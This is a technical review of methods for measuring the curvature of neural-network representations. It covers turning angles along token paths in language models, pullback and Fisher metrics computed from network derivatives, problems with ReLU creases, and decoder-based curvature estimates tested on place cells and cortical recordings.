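Hosseini and Fedorenko introduced the measure to language models by treating each token as a frame. Their main model was GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1,600 entries in each activation. They ran 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words through it and averaged the turning angles within each sentence at every layer.

The average turning angle was close to 120 degrees in the input layer, the same as for random points. It fell roughly 8 degrees by the middle layers and rose again towards the output, staying between about 105 and 120 degrees. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change with depth, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the fall. The same pattern appeared in two other transformers and in RWKV, a recurrent network that processes text without standard attention.

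Larger GPT-2 models straightened sentences more. So did models trained on more data, but the drop in turning angle from the first layer was about as large after 100 million words as after a billion. The angles themselves kept falling between 100 million and a billion words, so the first layer was getting straighter too. Many later results are also differences from the first layer, which can fail to show straightening that includes the first layer.

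Hosseini and Fedorenko propose that straightening helps the model predict the next word by continuing in the direction of the last step (linear extrapolation). In support, they found that GPT2-XL's own continuations followed straighter paths than the human originals, and that sentences with more predictable words were slightly straighter in the middle layers. However, the angles also fell in the later layers of BERT, which is trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so straightening doesn't seem to require training on next-word prediction.

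### What an angle above 90 degrees implies

An average angle of 112 degrees suggests that tokens are not closely spaced samples of a smooth curve. On such a curve, two steps would carry the activation almost twice as far as one, but two equal steps with a 112-degree turn between them carry it only 1.12 times as far. The relation t ≈ κs doesn't apply at such large angles, so dividing the angle by the step length wouldn't give the curvature of an underlying manifold. An analyst can't shorten the steps, because there are no activations between one token and the next.

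Angles this large also make linear extrapolation inaccurate. If the steps have equal length s and the turning angle is t, repeating the last step misses the next activation by 2s sin(t/2), which is 1.73 step lengths at 120 degrees and 1.66 at 112. Predicting no movement has an error of one step length, so extrapolation is the worse guess at any angle above 60 degrees. GPT2-XL could still extrapolate within a small number of directions. If the path is straight in those directions but each token also adds a large component of its own in other directions, the overall angle would still be large.

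The noise formula shows that hidden paths with different curvature can give the same average angle. Let √q be the typical size of the token-specific part. An average of 112 degrees could come from a straight path with steps of length 0.43√q, or from a path that turns by 60 degrees at each token with steps of length 0.54√q. A fall from 120 to 112 degrees might therefore mean a straighter path, longer steps or smaller token-specific parts.

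It could even happen without a smooth path. Attention copies information from earlier tokens into later ones, so neighbouring activations share content. Suppose each activation is an independent random vector plus a fraction a of the previous token's vector. The cosine of the turning angle is then

−(1 − a)² / [2(1 − a + a²)]

This gives an angle of 120 degrees at a = 0 and 90 degrees at a = 1. At a = 0.2 the angle is 112 degrees, so mixing in a fifth of the previous token would produce the whole effect.

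Some of Hosseini and Fedorenko's results fit this explanation. Disabling attention in the early layers of GPT2-XL reduced the straightening more than disabling any other component they tested. They also acknowledge that slowly changing context could straighten the path indirectly. Untrained models also mix tokens through attention but don't straighten sentences, so the model would have to learn the relevant mixing.

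### Shuffled text and longer contexts

A good control for language is to shuffle the tokens, which keeps the words but destroys their order. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, using Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, and 600 passages in which the last word is predictable only from the wider context. Straightening, which they define as the first layer's average angle minus the current layer's, peaked in layers 15 to 25. It was much weaker when they shuffled the tokens within each passage, so the set of words can't account for the effect. But shuffling also removes the phrases and repeated topics that make neighbouring activations similar, so the result is compatible with both extrapolation and learned mixing.

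They then tested whether paths become straighter as the model learns from its context. They placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model sequences that moved at random between adjacent words. After a long sequence, Gemma assigned higher scores to words that were neighbours on the grid, and its path through a new five-word walk was straighter than after a short sequence. This also happened in a harder version, where the walk included word pairs that had never been adjacent in the context.

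Across five context lengths, the average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores for neighbouring words. This is weaker evidence of a link than it appears, because any two quantities that rise steadily with context length will be highly correlated.

Hosseini and colleagues backed up these results with other measures, including effective dimension and Menger curvature. They rescaled every step to length 1 before calculating the Menger curvature, which removes its advantage over the turning angle. The triangle then has two sides of length 1 and a third of length 2 cos(t/2), and its area is ½ sin t. Four times the area divided by the product of the sides is

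2 sin t / [2 cos(t/2)] = 2 sin(t/2)

This Menger curvature equals 2 sin(t/2), which depends only on the turning angle t, so it adds no information. The reported difference between short and long contexts was larger for Menger curvature (1.39 standard deviations) than for the angle (0.75). One possible reason is that 2 sin(t/2) flattens out at large angles, which gives less weight to variation among the sharpest turns. The larger difference isn't independent evidence that the paths are straighter.

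The pattern did not hold in tasks made of separate questions and answers. When Gemma was given several examples of countries and their capitals, its path became steadily straighter over the repeated formatting between question and answer, but not over the answers, even though the analysis included only sequences that the model answered correctly. With riddles, the path through the answer was less straight after eight examples than after none. A model can evidently learn a task from its context without its path becoming straighter over the answer.

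Averages over whole sentences can also hide differences between positions. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) found that a language model's path through a story was straighter at the ends of sentences, with larger steps afterwards. Two texts could therefore have different average angles only because their mix of short and long sentences differs.

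### Straightness and the model's confidence

If a straight path makes the next token easier to predict, the model should be more confident after a straight stretch. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) tested this in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. For each token, they averaged three recent turning angles and compared the average with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

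Sharper turns correlated with higher entropy, most strongly around the layers where the paths were straightest. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so the angle accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy. In Pythia, the correlation and the straightening appeared together around 0.7% of the way through training.

King and colleagues also intervened on activations directly, moving one at a time by a fifth of the length of its next step and trying 300 directions for each token. Moving an activation in random directions, or in the directions in which activations vary most overall, changed the angle but had no consistent effect on entropy. When they moved it within the plane of its two most recent steps, increases in the angle went with increases in entropy. They adjusted for some kinds of movement changing the angle more than others.

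This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the angle. Moving an activation along its recent path also changes its content, in directions that recent tokens have used. Changing the angle requires moving an activation, so it is difficult to tell whether the model responds to the angle or to the new position.

In a final experiment, they trained small GPT-2 models with an added penalty on turning angles in two middle layers. The models' entropy fell slightly, meaning they became a little more confident, but their prediction error on held-out text stayed about the same. The entropy comparison used only sentences whose angles had changed in the intended direction, which could make the effect look more consistent than it is. Harrington and colleagues added a straightness penalty to PredNet, a network that predicts the next video frame, and its mean squared error rose from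 0.0069 to 0.0098. That was still well below the 0.0212 from copying the previous frame. Neither experiment supports the idea that making a path straighter improves prediction.

### One token across many layers

The same formula also applies to the path of one token through successive layers, rather than the path of successive tokens through one layer. Each step is then the change that a layer makes to the token's activation. This path doesn't lie on the representation manifold of any single layer, so its bends reflect how the network processes the token and don't directly measure the shape of a layer's activation cloud.

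Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, measured layer-wise angles in BERT and related models. Their null model keeps each step's length but randomizes its direction, which gives a baseline of 90 degrees. They counted angles below 80 degrees as flat and angles above 100 degrees as sharp. In the large version of BERT, 527 of 2,300 angles were flat and 106 were sharp, while the null model produced neither.

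The null model is very easy to reject. In 768 dimensions, the size of standard BERT's activations, the angle between two random directions has a standard deviation of only about 2 degrees. An angle 10 degrees from perpendicular is almost impossible by chance, so even weak relationships between layers will produce a significant result. Di Sipio and colleagues treat both flat and sharp angles as evidence of a curved space, but a flat angle means that two layers moved the token in similar directions. The counts show that successive updates are related, which could happen just as well in a flat space.

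They also divided the total length of each path by the straight-line distance between its ends, which gives a ratio of 1 for a straight path. The large BERT's average was 10.07, compared with 4.72 for the null model, so later layers undo much of the movement made by earlier ones. Part of the difference may come from normalisation. BERT rescales its activations after every layer, which limits how far apart the two ends can be, whereas the random paths are free to drift. A small DeBERTa model fell slightly below the null ratio.

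Another of their experiments used 50 sets of three related sentences to test how context affects ambiguous words. In their example, the full sentence is "They went to the river bank yesterday". A second version removes "river", which settles the meaning of "bank", and a third removes "yesterday", which doesn't. Across the 50 sets, removing the word that settles the meaning changed the ambiguous word's layer-wise angles in BERT by an average of 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, while removing the other word changed them by about 1 degree. The researchers compare this to the way the Sun's mass bends starlight. But the two edits aren't equivalent, because removing "river" changes the word next to "bank" and also moves "bank" one position earlier, while removing "yesterday" leaves its position alone. A fairer test would replace "river" with another word of the same length in tokens.

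## Curvature from the network's own derivatives

A neural network is an explicit function, so anyone who has its weights can differentiate it instead of inferring the manifold's shape from scattered activations. The software that trains networks already computes first derivatives automatically, and it can differentiate those to get second derivatives. The derivatives at one input describe the representation manifold around that input's activation, without requiring neighbouring points or a sequence of steps.

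### The pullback metric

Suppose that the inputs have d coordinates and the layer has D. The Jacobian J is the D × d matrix of first derivatives of the map from inputs to activations. If the input moves by a small step u, the activation moves by about Ju, and the squared length of that movement is

|Ju|² = uᵀ(JᵀJ)u

The d × d matrix G = JᵀJ is the pullback metric, which gives small input changes the lengths and angles of the activation changes they produce. Each diagonal entry is the squared rate at which the activation moves as one input coordinate changes. An off-diagonal entry is zero if its two input coordinates move the activation in perpendicular directions.

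For example, the map (x, y) → (x, y, 0.05(x² + y²)) bends a flat plane into a bowl. The columns of its Jacobian are (1, 0, 0.1x) and (0, 1, 0.1y), so the metric's entries are

G(x, x) = 1 + 0.01x², G(x, y) = 0.01xy, G(y, y) = 1 + 0.01y²

At the bottom of the bowl, G is the identity matrix and small steps keep their length. At (10, 0), G(x, x) is 2, so a small step in the x direction becomes √2 times as long, while a step in the y direction keeps its length. The square root of the determinant of G is the area magnification, which is 1 at the bottom and about 1.41 at (10, 0).

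### From the metric to intrinsic curvature

The metric at a single point says nothing about curvature, since a flat sheet also has the identity as its metric. Intrinsic curvature depends on how the metric varies. The first step is to calculate the Christoffel symbols, which describe how the coordinate directions turn and stretch along the surface:

Γ(a; b, c) = ½ Σₘ G⁻¹(a, m) [∂_b G(m, c) + ∂_c G(m, b) − ∂ₘ G(b, c)]

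Here ∂_b is the derivative with respect to input coordinate b. On the bowl, Γ(x; y, y) = 0.01x / (1 + 0.01(x² + y²)). Nonzero symbols don't imply curvature, because polar coordinates on a flat sheet have them too. The next step combines their derivatives and products into the Riemann tensor, which is zero on any intrinsically flat region whatever the coordinates:

R(a; b, c, e) = ∂_c Γ(a; e, b) − ∂_e Γ(a; c, b) + Σₘ [Γ(a; c, m) Γ(m; e, b) − Γ(a; e, m) Γ(m; c, b)]

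The sectional curvature is the intrinsic curvature of the patch that two directions span, the K(i, j) of the Gauss equation. For coordinate directions i and j,

K(i, j) = Σₘ G(i, m) R(m; j, i, j) / [G(i, i) G(j, j) − G(i, j)²]

At the bottom of the bowl all the Christoffel symbols are zero, but the x-derivative of Γ(x; y, y) is 0.01, so K = 0.01. This is the value for a sphere of radius 10, which has the same shape as the bowl near that point. The scalar curvature is the sum of K over all ordered pairs of perpendicular directions, so on a surface it is 2K, or 0.02 here.

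The number of quantities grows quickly with the number of input coordinates. The last column is for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each:

| Quantity | Independent entries | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | d(d+1)/2 | 3 | 55 | 307,720 |
| Christoffel symbols | d²(d+1)/2 | 6 | 550 | 241 million |
| Riemann tensor | d²(d²−1)/12 | 1 | 825 | 31 billion |

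Computing the metric requires the network's first derivatives, which take about one pass through the network per input coordinate. The Christoffel symbols and the Riemann tensor require only second derivatives. The third derivatives in the formula for the Riemann tensor cancel, and the Gauss equation gives the same result without them. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the curvature calculation computationally demanding and numerically difficult even with two input coordinates, and did not attempt it for MNIST.

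Varying the input in only two directions takes less computation. It requires two first derivatives and three second derivatives at each point, however large the network is. The result is the intrinsic curvature of one two-dimensional surface of activations, which can differ from the sectional curvature of the larger manifold that contains it.

### Inputs to a layer, or a layer to the outputs

Researchers use the term "pullback metric" for two different metrics. The Jacobian of the map from inputs to a layer gives a metric on the inputs, and the curvature of that metric is the intrinsic curvature of the representation manifold. The Jacobian of the map from a layer to the network's outputs gives a metric on activation space. Under this second metric, the distance between two nearby activations depends on how much the outputs change when one replaces the other.

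For a language model, the natural measure of a change in behaviour is the change in its next-token probabilities. Let h be the final activation, W the matrix that turns it into one score per token, and p the list of probabilities that the softmax function produces from those scores. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the resulting metric, known as the Fisher information metric:

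G(h) = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

The derivative of log p(t) with respect to h is w_t − w̄, where w_t is token t's row of W and w̄ is the probability-weighted average row. Averaging the products of these derivatives over tokens gives the formula, so G is the covariance matrix of the rows of W under the model's predictions. A step u changes the model's behaviour only if it changes the scores of likely tokens by different amounts.

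With two possible tokens, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the square of the change a step makes in the gap between their scores. This factor is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has 99% probability, so the same step has a squared length about 25 times smaller where the model is confident. For an earlier layer, the metric is JᵀGJ, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between.

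The two metrics can give different curvatures for the same activations. Suppose the final activations fill a flat plane whose two coordinates control the relative probabilities of three tokens. The plane has zero curvature as a shape in activation space but an intrinsic curvature of 0.25 everywhere under the Fisher metric. This is because replacing each probability p by 2√p turns Fisher lengths into ordinary lengths and places all possible predictions on a sphere of radius 2. The 0.25 comes entirely from the softmax and would be the same for any model.

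Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) argue in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that the metric derived from a language model's outputs is the right one for steering it, because ordinary distance gives equal weight to all 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, most of which barely affect behaviour. This is a good reason to use the output metric when choosing a path between two activations, but the metric does not measure how the cloud of activations bends.

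The output metric is also very large. Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, study image networks in which one layer holds 257 tokens of 768 numbers each, so the full metric has about 4 × 10¹⁰ entries. They avoid storing it by using automatic differentiation, which can multiply the Jacobian or its transpose by a chosen vector without building the matrix. Roughly 140 pairs of these products were enough to find the 20 directions that affect the output most. The top 20 directions accounted for about 96% of the output's sensitivity in a network that estimates depth from a photograph, but only 33% for the summary vector of another network, DINOv2, so a short list of directions approximates the full metric poorly there.

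### Directions with zero length

The matrix JᵀJ can't have a higher rank than J. If a network's output has fewer coordinates than the layer, some steps in activation space leave the output unchanged, and their length under the output metric is zero. In one of Oozeer and colleagues' tasks, the output is eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for any other answer. They must add up to one, so the metric has a rank of at most 7, and at least 4,089 of Llama's 4,096 directions have zero length. The same happens with the map from inputs to a layer if the inputs have more coordinates than the layer.

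A matrix of this kind has no inverse, and the Christoffel symbols cannot be computed without one. Oozeer et al. and Bond et al. therefore replace G with G + εI, where I is the identity and ε is small. Every direction then has a nonzero length, and the lengths of directions that matter for behaviour barely change.

This fix works for finding sensitive directions, but it can determine the curvature. Take a layer with two coordinates and a single output, f = 0.05(x² + y²). The metric has rank 1, and after adding εI its intrinsic curvature is

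K = 0.01 / (ε + 0.01(x² + y²))²

At (10, 0), ε has little effect: K is 0.0083 for ε = 0.1 and 0.0098 for ε = 0.01. At the origin, where the output is locally insensitive to both coordinates, the same change in ε raises K from 1 to 100. Anyone who reports a curvature from such a metric should also report ε and check how much the curvature depends on it.

Another solution is to measure only steps along the representation manifold. Mabrok multiplies the Fisher metric on both sides by the Jacobian of a coordinate system for the manifold, which gives a d × d matrix, where d is the manifold's dimension. This matrix has an inverse as long as every step along the manifold changes the predictions. To use this method, the analyst must already know the manifold's tangent directions.

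Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, train an encoder that compresses BERT's 768-entry activations to 64 numbers. They use JJᵀ instead of JᵀJ, where J is the encoder's Jacobian. JᵀJ would be a 768 × 768 matrix with a rank of at most 64, so it would have no inverse, whereas JJᵀ is 64 × 64 and usually has one. They call JJᵀ a co-metric and describe the usual name, pullback metric, as an "abuse of language". A co-metric measures gradients in the 64-dimensional space, and its inverse measures steps there. They still add 10⁻⁶ times the identity to JJᵀ before inverting it, then add 10⁻² times the identity to the inverse. Any differentiable encoder gives such a matrix, even one with random weights, so a valid metric isn't evidence that the encoder has found a manifold.

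### Pushing a curve through the network

Extrinsic curvature is easier to compute, at least for a curve. The analyst chooses a curve of inputs x(θ), such as a circle, and differentiates the network's activations h(θ) twice with respect to θ. This gives the velocity v and acceleration a at each point, and the formula for a moving point then gives the curvature κ. The method is practical for very large networks because it needs only two derivatives in a single direction and no matrix inverse. It also detects how a curve bends, which the pullback metric can't do because every curve is intrinsically flat.

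Poole and colleagues used this formula to study what depth does to a circle. Their networks had 1,000 units per layer, random weights, and tanh as the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. In the limit of wide layers, they derived how curvature changes from one layer to the next:

κ̄² (new layer) = 3χ₂/χ₁² + κ̄² (previous layer)/χ₁

The barred curvature is the curvature times the square root of the layer's width, which makes wide and narrow layers comparable. χ₁ is the average factor by which a layer multiplies the squared length of a small step. It depends on the activation function's first derivative, while χ₂ depends on the second.

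If χ₁ is greater than 1, each layer stretches the curve. Stretching alone would lower its curvature, just as enlarging a circle does, and the second term represents this effect. The first term is the new curvature added by the bend in the activation function. The two effects eventually balance at κ̄² = 3χ₂/(χ₁(χ₁ − 1)), but the curve keeps getting longer. With χ₁ = 2, ten layers make it 32 times as long. At constant curvature, its total turning angle also grows 32-fold. Averaging κ over the curve would miss this growth, so the total turning angle is worth reporting as well.

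Simulations of individual random networks closely matched the formula. The formula doesn't describe trained networks, but it is a useful baseline for them because it shows how much bending comes from depth without any learning.

### Networks with creases

All these formulas need second derivatives, and many networks don't have useful ones. The most common activation function in image networks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and applies one linear map (plus a constant) within each. The manifold therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Exact differentiation gives zero curvature inside every piece, and all the bending is at the creases, where the second derivative doesn't exist.

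The map x → (x, ReLU(x)) has a single crease. The curve runs horizontally for negative x, then turns by 45 degrees at x = 0 and continues in a straight line. One might try to estimate its curvature by finite differences, taking the activations at x − s, x and x + s and using the differences between them in place of v and a. The results depend on the step s:

| Step s | Estimated curvature at x = 0 | Estimated curvature at x = 0.05 |
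|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 72 | 0 |

At the crease, the estimate is about 0.72/s, where s is the step size, so it grows without limit as the step shrinks. At a point a short distance away, the estimate rises as the step shrinks, then drops to zero once the three points all lie on the same side of the crease. None of these values is correct. Only the total turn of 45 degrees is independent of the step, so for a ReLU network it makes more sense to report the turn over a stated distance than the curvature at a point.

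Folding a sheet of paper doesn't stretch it, so a crease adds no intrinsic curvature. A piecewise flat surface can therefore have intrinsic curvature only at the isolated points where creases meet, such as the corners of a cube. Randomly chosen inputs will almost never fall on one of these points, so a calculation at those inputs will almost always miss the curvature.

With smooth activation functions, the second derivatives needed to compute curvature exist everywhere. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, looks like ReLU with a rounded corner, and the curve x → (x, GELU(x)) has a curvature of 0.57 at x = 0. Finite differences converge to this value as the step shrinks. But a network can make the corner sharper by using larger weights. If a unit multiplies its input by 100 before applying GELU and the next layer divides the result by 100, the curvature at zero becomes 57. This value is correct, but the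 curvature is this high only within a few hundredths of zero. If real inputs are much further apart than that, they will still follow the 45-degree turn, but the curvature estimated from them will not be close to 57.

### Stretching and bending in trained networks

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested whether networks trained to classify inputs magnify the regions near their decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes. This magnification can make it easier to separate similar inputs that belong to different classes. They measured the magnification of area or volume as √det G, which needs only first derivatives.

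In their simplest experiments, the researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 5, 20 or 250 units to classify points in a plane, where a wavy line separated the two classes. Before training, the magnification had no clear relation to the line. After training, it was highest near the line, and the wider networks followed the line more closely. The researchers then measured magnification along straight paths between pairs of MNIST digits and pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs. It peaked near the middle of each path, where the prediction changed, and in a 34-layer image network the contrast increased with depth. A ReLU version of that network behaved similarly, so creases are much less of a problem for magnification than for curvature.

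The evidence for magnification is fairly good, although some of it comes from unrealistic inputs, such as an image halfway between a horse and a frog. The researchers therefore also tested computer-generated digits that look ambiguous, and found more magnification there on average than at ordinary test digits. SimCLR, a method of training on unlabelled images, was an exception and showed no clear pattern. The researchers suspect this is because SimCLR rescales its activations to a fixed length.

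Magnification can vary across a surface that has no curvature. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + x³, y) magnifies area by 1 + 3x², but the result is still a flat plane. When Zavatone-Veth and colleagues calculated the scalar curvature of their small networks, it developed a pattern related to the task, but they found this pattern harder to interpret than the magnification. They also derived that, before training, the curvature of an extremely wide layer with random weights depends only on the input's distance from the origin. With a standard S-shaped activation function, this curvature is negative everywhere except at the origin, so negative curvature in a trained network is not in itself a sign of learning.

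Stretching and curvature can peak in different places. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained small tanh networks to report whether exactly one of two input angles lay in the upper half of its circle. The inputs formed a product of two circles, which is intrinsically flat, so any intrinsic curvature in the hidden layer came from the network. Stretching, as measured by the metric, was greatest at the class boundaries, but the curvature peaked at the class centres.

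The peaks arise because the answer depends only on the sine of each angle. Training reduces the weights on the cosines almost to zero, which squashes each circle into a thin loop that doubles back at the class centres. Similarly, an ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 0.1 looks almost like a straight segment but has a curvature of 100 at each end. If the cosine weights reached zero, the metric would lose rank at these folds. The curvature formula divides by the metric's determinant, so its largest values are the least reliable.

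Brandon and colleagues also compared networks initialised with small and large random weights. With small initial weights, the curvature peaks were regular and the network gave correct answers in a region of inputs it hadn't seen in training. With large initial weights, the surface was mostly flat with small, irregular peaks, and the network failed in that region. Adding noise to the angles during training lowered the curvature at the class centres, and enough noise made it negative. The differences were clear, but the networks were tiny and the researchers designed the input manifold themselves. The experiments don't show that the curvature peaks caused the better generalisation, because discarding the cosines could have produced both.

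### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates its internal state over time, so its representation can change shape while it processes a single input. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) extend the pullback metric to this case. They prove that if the possible input sequences form an m-dimensional family, the network's states lie on a manifold of at most m + 1 dimensions, with time as the extra dimension.

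To obtain the metric, they follow a matrix A alongside the state x. Each column of A is the derivative of the state with respect to one input parameter, and it evolves according to

dA/dt = (Wφ′(x) − I)A + B du/dκ

where W contains the recurrent weights, φ′ is the derivative of the activation function, B contains the input weights, and du/dκ is the rate at which the input changes with its parameters κ (here not a curvature). A starts at zero, because the initial state is the same for every input. The part of the metric that concerns the inputs is then AᵀA.

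In a network that had to use one input and ignore another, depending on context, the manifold gradually compressed the irrelevant input. In a network that had to remember a sequence of inputs, the states lay on a torus with more than two dimensions, which changed shape as the network retrieved different items. This is direct evidence that the networks compute by changing lengths and angles along the manifold, but weaker evidence about curvature. In a simple example with a circle of inputs, Pellegrino and Chadwick show that a trained network stretches the circle near the class boundaries, but a metric on a circle has only one entry, so it can describe only stretching.

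The metric also loses rank at the start and end of some computations. At the start, no input has affected the state, so the input directions have zero length. If the network settles at a fixed point, the time direction has zero length there. The intrinsic curvature of the full manifold is therefore undefined at the start and becomes unreliable as the network settles.

### Comparing two networks by their metrics

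Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino avoid calculating curvature altogether. Their method, metric similarity analysis, compares the pullback metrics of two networks that receive the same inputs. At each input, it solves

G₁v = λG₂v

for the values of λ, which are the ratios of the squared lengths that the two networks give to the same steps. The distance between the networks at that input is

1 − √(λ_min / λ_max)

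and the overall distance is the average over the input manifold. If the second network doubles every length, all the λ are equal and the distance is 0. If it doubles lengths in one direction only, the ratio of the λ is 4 and the distance is 0.5.

This method separated networks trained from small initial weights from those trained from large ones, although rotating one cloud of points onto the other made them look nearly identical. Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino also applied it to two kinds of network that had to remember a pair of angles, a recurrent network and a state-space model, which passes information through a chain of simpler dynamical blocks. The method grouped the trained networks by type across different random initial weights and distinguished them from untrained ones. Only the recurrent network kept a similar geometry throughout the delay before the answer.

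They then used the Fisher metric to study the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL on a two-dimensional family of prompts made by blending four text embeddings. Increasing guidance, a setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt, at first made the geometry less like that of the unguided model, but past a certain strength the two became more similar again.

The method can give a small distance between two manifolds with different curvature, because it ignores any factor that multiplies all lengths at a point equally, even if that factor varies from point to point. An angle-preserving map of a sphere has this kind of varying scale, so the distance between part of a sphere and a flat plane with suitable coordinates is zero. For one-dimensional inputs there is only one λ, so the distance is zero for every pair of curves, including Claude 3.5 Haiku's twisting character-count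 curve and a straight line.

### Which directions to differentiate in

These methods don't need a dense sample and can compute curvature exactly at a single input, even on a 20-dimensional manifold where an estimate from neighbouring points would require an impossible amount of data. However, the derivatives cover every direction in which the input could change, including many in which real inputs never vary. For example, most small changes to the 784 pixels of a digit image add something like static, and very few produce another plausible digit.

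The curvature computed from a network's derivatives can be very different from the curvature of its activations on real inputs. Suppose that a network maps (x, y) to (x, y, 0.05y²). Its derivatives give a surface with a principal curvature of 0.1 in the y direction at y = 0. If y is zero for all real inputs, their activations lie on a straight line, and the surface curves only in a direction in which those activations don't vary.

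Input directions are harder to define for language models. A model reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has its own vector. One can differentiate with respect to that vector, but a small step away from it usually leads to a point that matches no token. Following such steps may show how the model would respond to inputs that text can't produce, and little about the activations that text does produce.

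The problem disappears if the analyst controls the inputs, as in the experiments with angles, or can describe them with a few known parameters, such as an object's position and orientation. Otherwise, the analyst has to get the relevant directions from data. They can estimate the tangent space of the inputs and push it forward through the Jacobian, or train a decoder that maps a few coordinates to realistic activations and differentiate the decoder instead of the network. Both methods again require a sample that covers the manifold well.

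## Curvature of smooth surfaces fitted to activations

A decoder is a network that turns a few coordinates, called latent variables, into a full activation. If an analyst trains one to reproduce a layer's activations, its outputs form a smooth surface through them, and its derivatives give the surface's curvature. The formulas from the previous section apply, with the decoder in place of the original network. The number of latent variables is the assumed intrinsic dimension d, so the pullback metric is a small d × d matrix. Training uses all the activations, which can average out noise that would make an estimate from a small neighbourhood unreliable.

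### Fitting a circle, sphere or torus

Acosta, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Extrinsic Curvature in Neural Manifolds*, developed a version of this approach for recordings of neurons, and it works the same way on the activations of an artificial layer. The first step is to choose the surface's topology, meaning the features that survive stretching and bending. Persistent homology can suggest a topology by joining points over increasingly long distances and recording which holes last. A single lasting loop suggests a ring, a cavity without loops suggests a sphere, and two loops with a cavity suggest a torus.

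The second step is to train a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns each activation into a probability distribution over the latent variables, and its decoder turns a random draw from that distribution back into an activation. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the distributions close to a fixed reference distribution. Acosta and colleagues restrict the latent variables to the chosen circle, sphere or torus, whereas an ordinary VAE has a flat latent space. Their decoder uses tanh or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), so its second derivatives exist everywhere.

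The last step is to calculate the mean curvature vector at each point:

H = (1/d) Σᵢⱼ G⁻¹(i, j) [∂ᵢ∂ⱼf − Σₖ Γ(k; i, j) ∂ₖf]

Here f is the decoder, G is its pullback metric and Γ are the Christoffel symbols. The second term in the bracket removes the part of the second derivative that runs along the surface, which leaves the second fundamental form. H is the average of this form over the tangent directions. For the ring of radius 10, G is 100, the Christoffel symbols are zero and the second derivative is −(10 cos θ, 10 sin θ, 0, …, 0), so H points towards the centre and has length 0.1. The paper's general formula uses the number of neurons instead of d, which would make the ring's curvature shrink as neurons were added, but its worked examples use d.

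Bends in opposite directions cancel in this average. A saddle with principal curvatures of 0.1 and −0.1 has a mean curvature H of zero, so H can miss bending that the full second fundamental form would show.

The latent coordinates are arbitrary because two decoders can fit the same circle equally well but space the coordinates differently along it. Acosta and colleagues therefore plot curvature against distance along the fitted surface. When they know the true coordinate, such as an animal's position, they can instead train the latent variable to match it.

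### Tests on known shapes and on place cells

Acosta and colleagues tested the method on circles, spheres and tori with smooth bumps, shapes whose curvature they could calculate. For circles in two dimensions, the reported error ranged from 0.5% to 5% as the noise rose from zero to 12% of the radius. Varying the number of simulated neurons from 3 to 25 had little effect on the error. On spheres, the error was about twice as large.

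These percentages make the estimates look more accurate than they are. The error is the squared difference between the true and estimated curvature, divided by the sum of their squares, with each term integrated over the surface. If the two curvatures are about the same size overall, a reported error of 5% means the estimate is typically off by √(2 × 0.05), or about 32%, and an error of 0.5% means it is off by about 10%. This accuracy is good for a second derivative estimated from noisy points, but it was achieved with 25 neurons, whereas a Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 coordinates. Noise of 12% of the radius in each of those coordinates would displace every point by nearly eight radii.

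They then applied the method to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The recordings came from rats running around a circular track, so the researchers chose a circle as the latent space and trained its angle to match the rat's position. One dataset had 12 cells and 828 one-second time points, and another had 40 cells and 8,327 time points. In both datasets, curvature had several peaks around the track, and the 40-cell dataset had more peaks.

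Acosta and colleagues match these peaks to the places where individual cells fire. In their simulation of three place cells, however, curvature peaked between the cells' preferred places. Both patterns are possible because the shape depends on how much the cells' firing ranges overlap. The true curvature of the real recordings is unknown, and the match with the firing pattern is a plausibility check that doesn't confirm the size of the peaks.

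### Ten latent variables in the visual cortex

*Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* replaces the VAE with a normalising flow, an invertible network trained to assign high probability to the data. Running the network backwards gives the decoder. An invertible network needs as many latent variables as data channels, so the researchers added a penalty that pushes the important variation into the first ten latent variables and treated the rest as noise.

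They used three recordings from the visual areas V1 and V4 of a resting macaque, each about 22 minutes long with 774 or 838 channels. The latent distribution was a mixture of four Gaussians, and they treated each as a separate ten-dimensional manifold. They then approximated the decoder for each one by a quadratic function of the ten latent variables. If A(i, j) is the vector of second derivatives with respect to latent variables i and j, and the superscript ⊥ keeps only its part perpendicular to the surface, the sectional curvature is

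K(i, j) = [A(i, i)^⊥ · A(j, j)^⊥ − |A(i, j)^⊥|²] / [G(i, i) G(j, j) − G(i, j)²]

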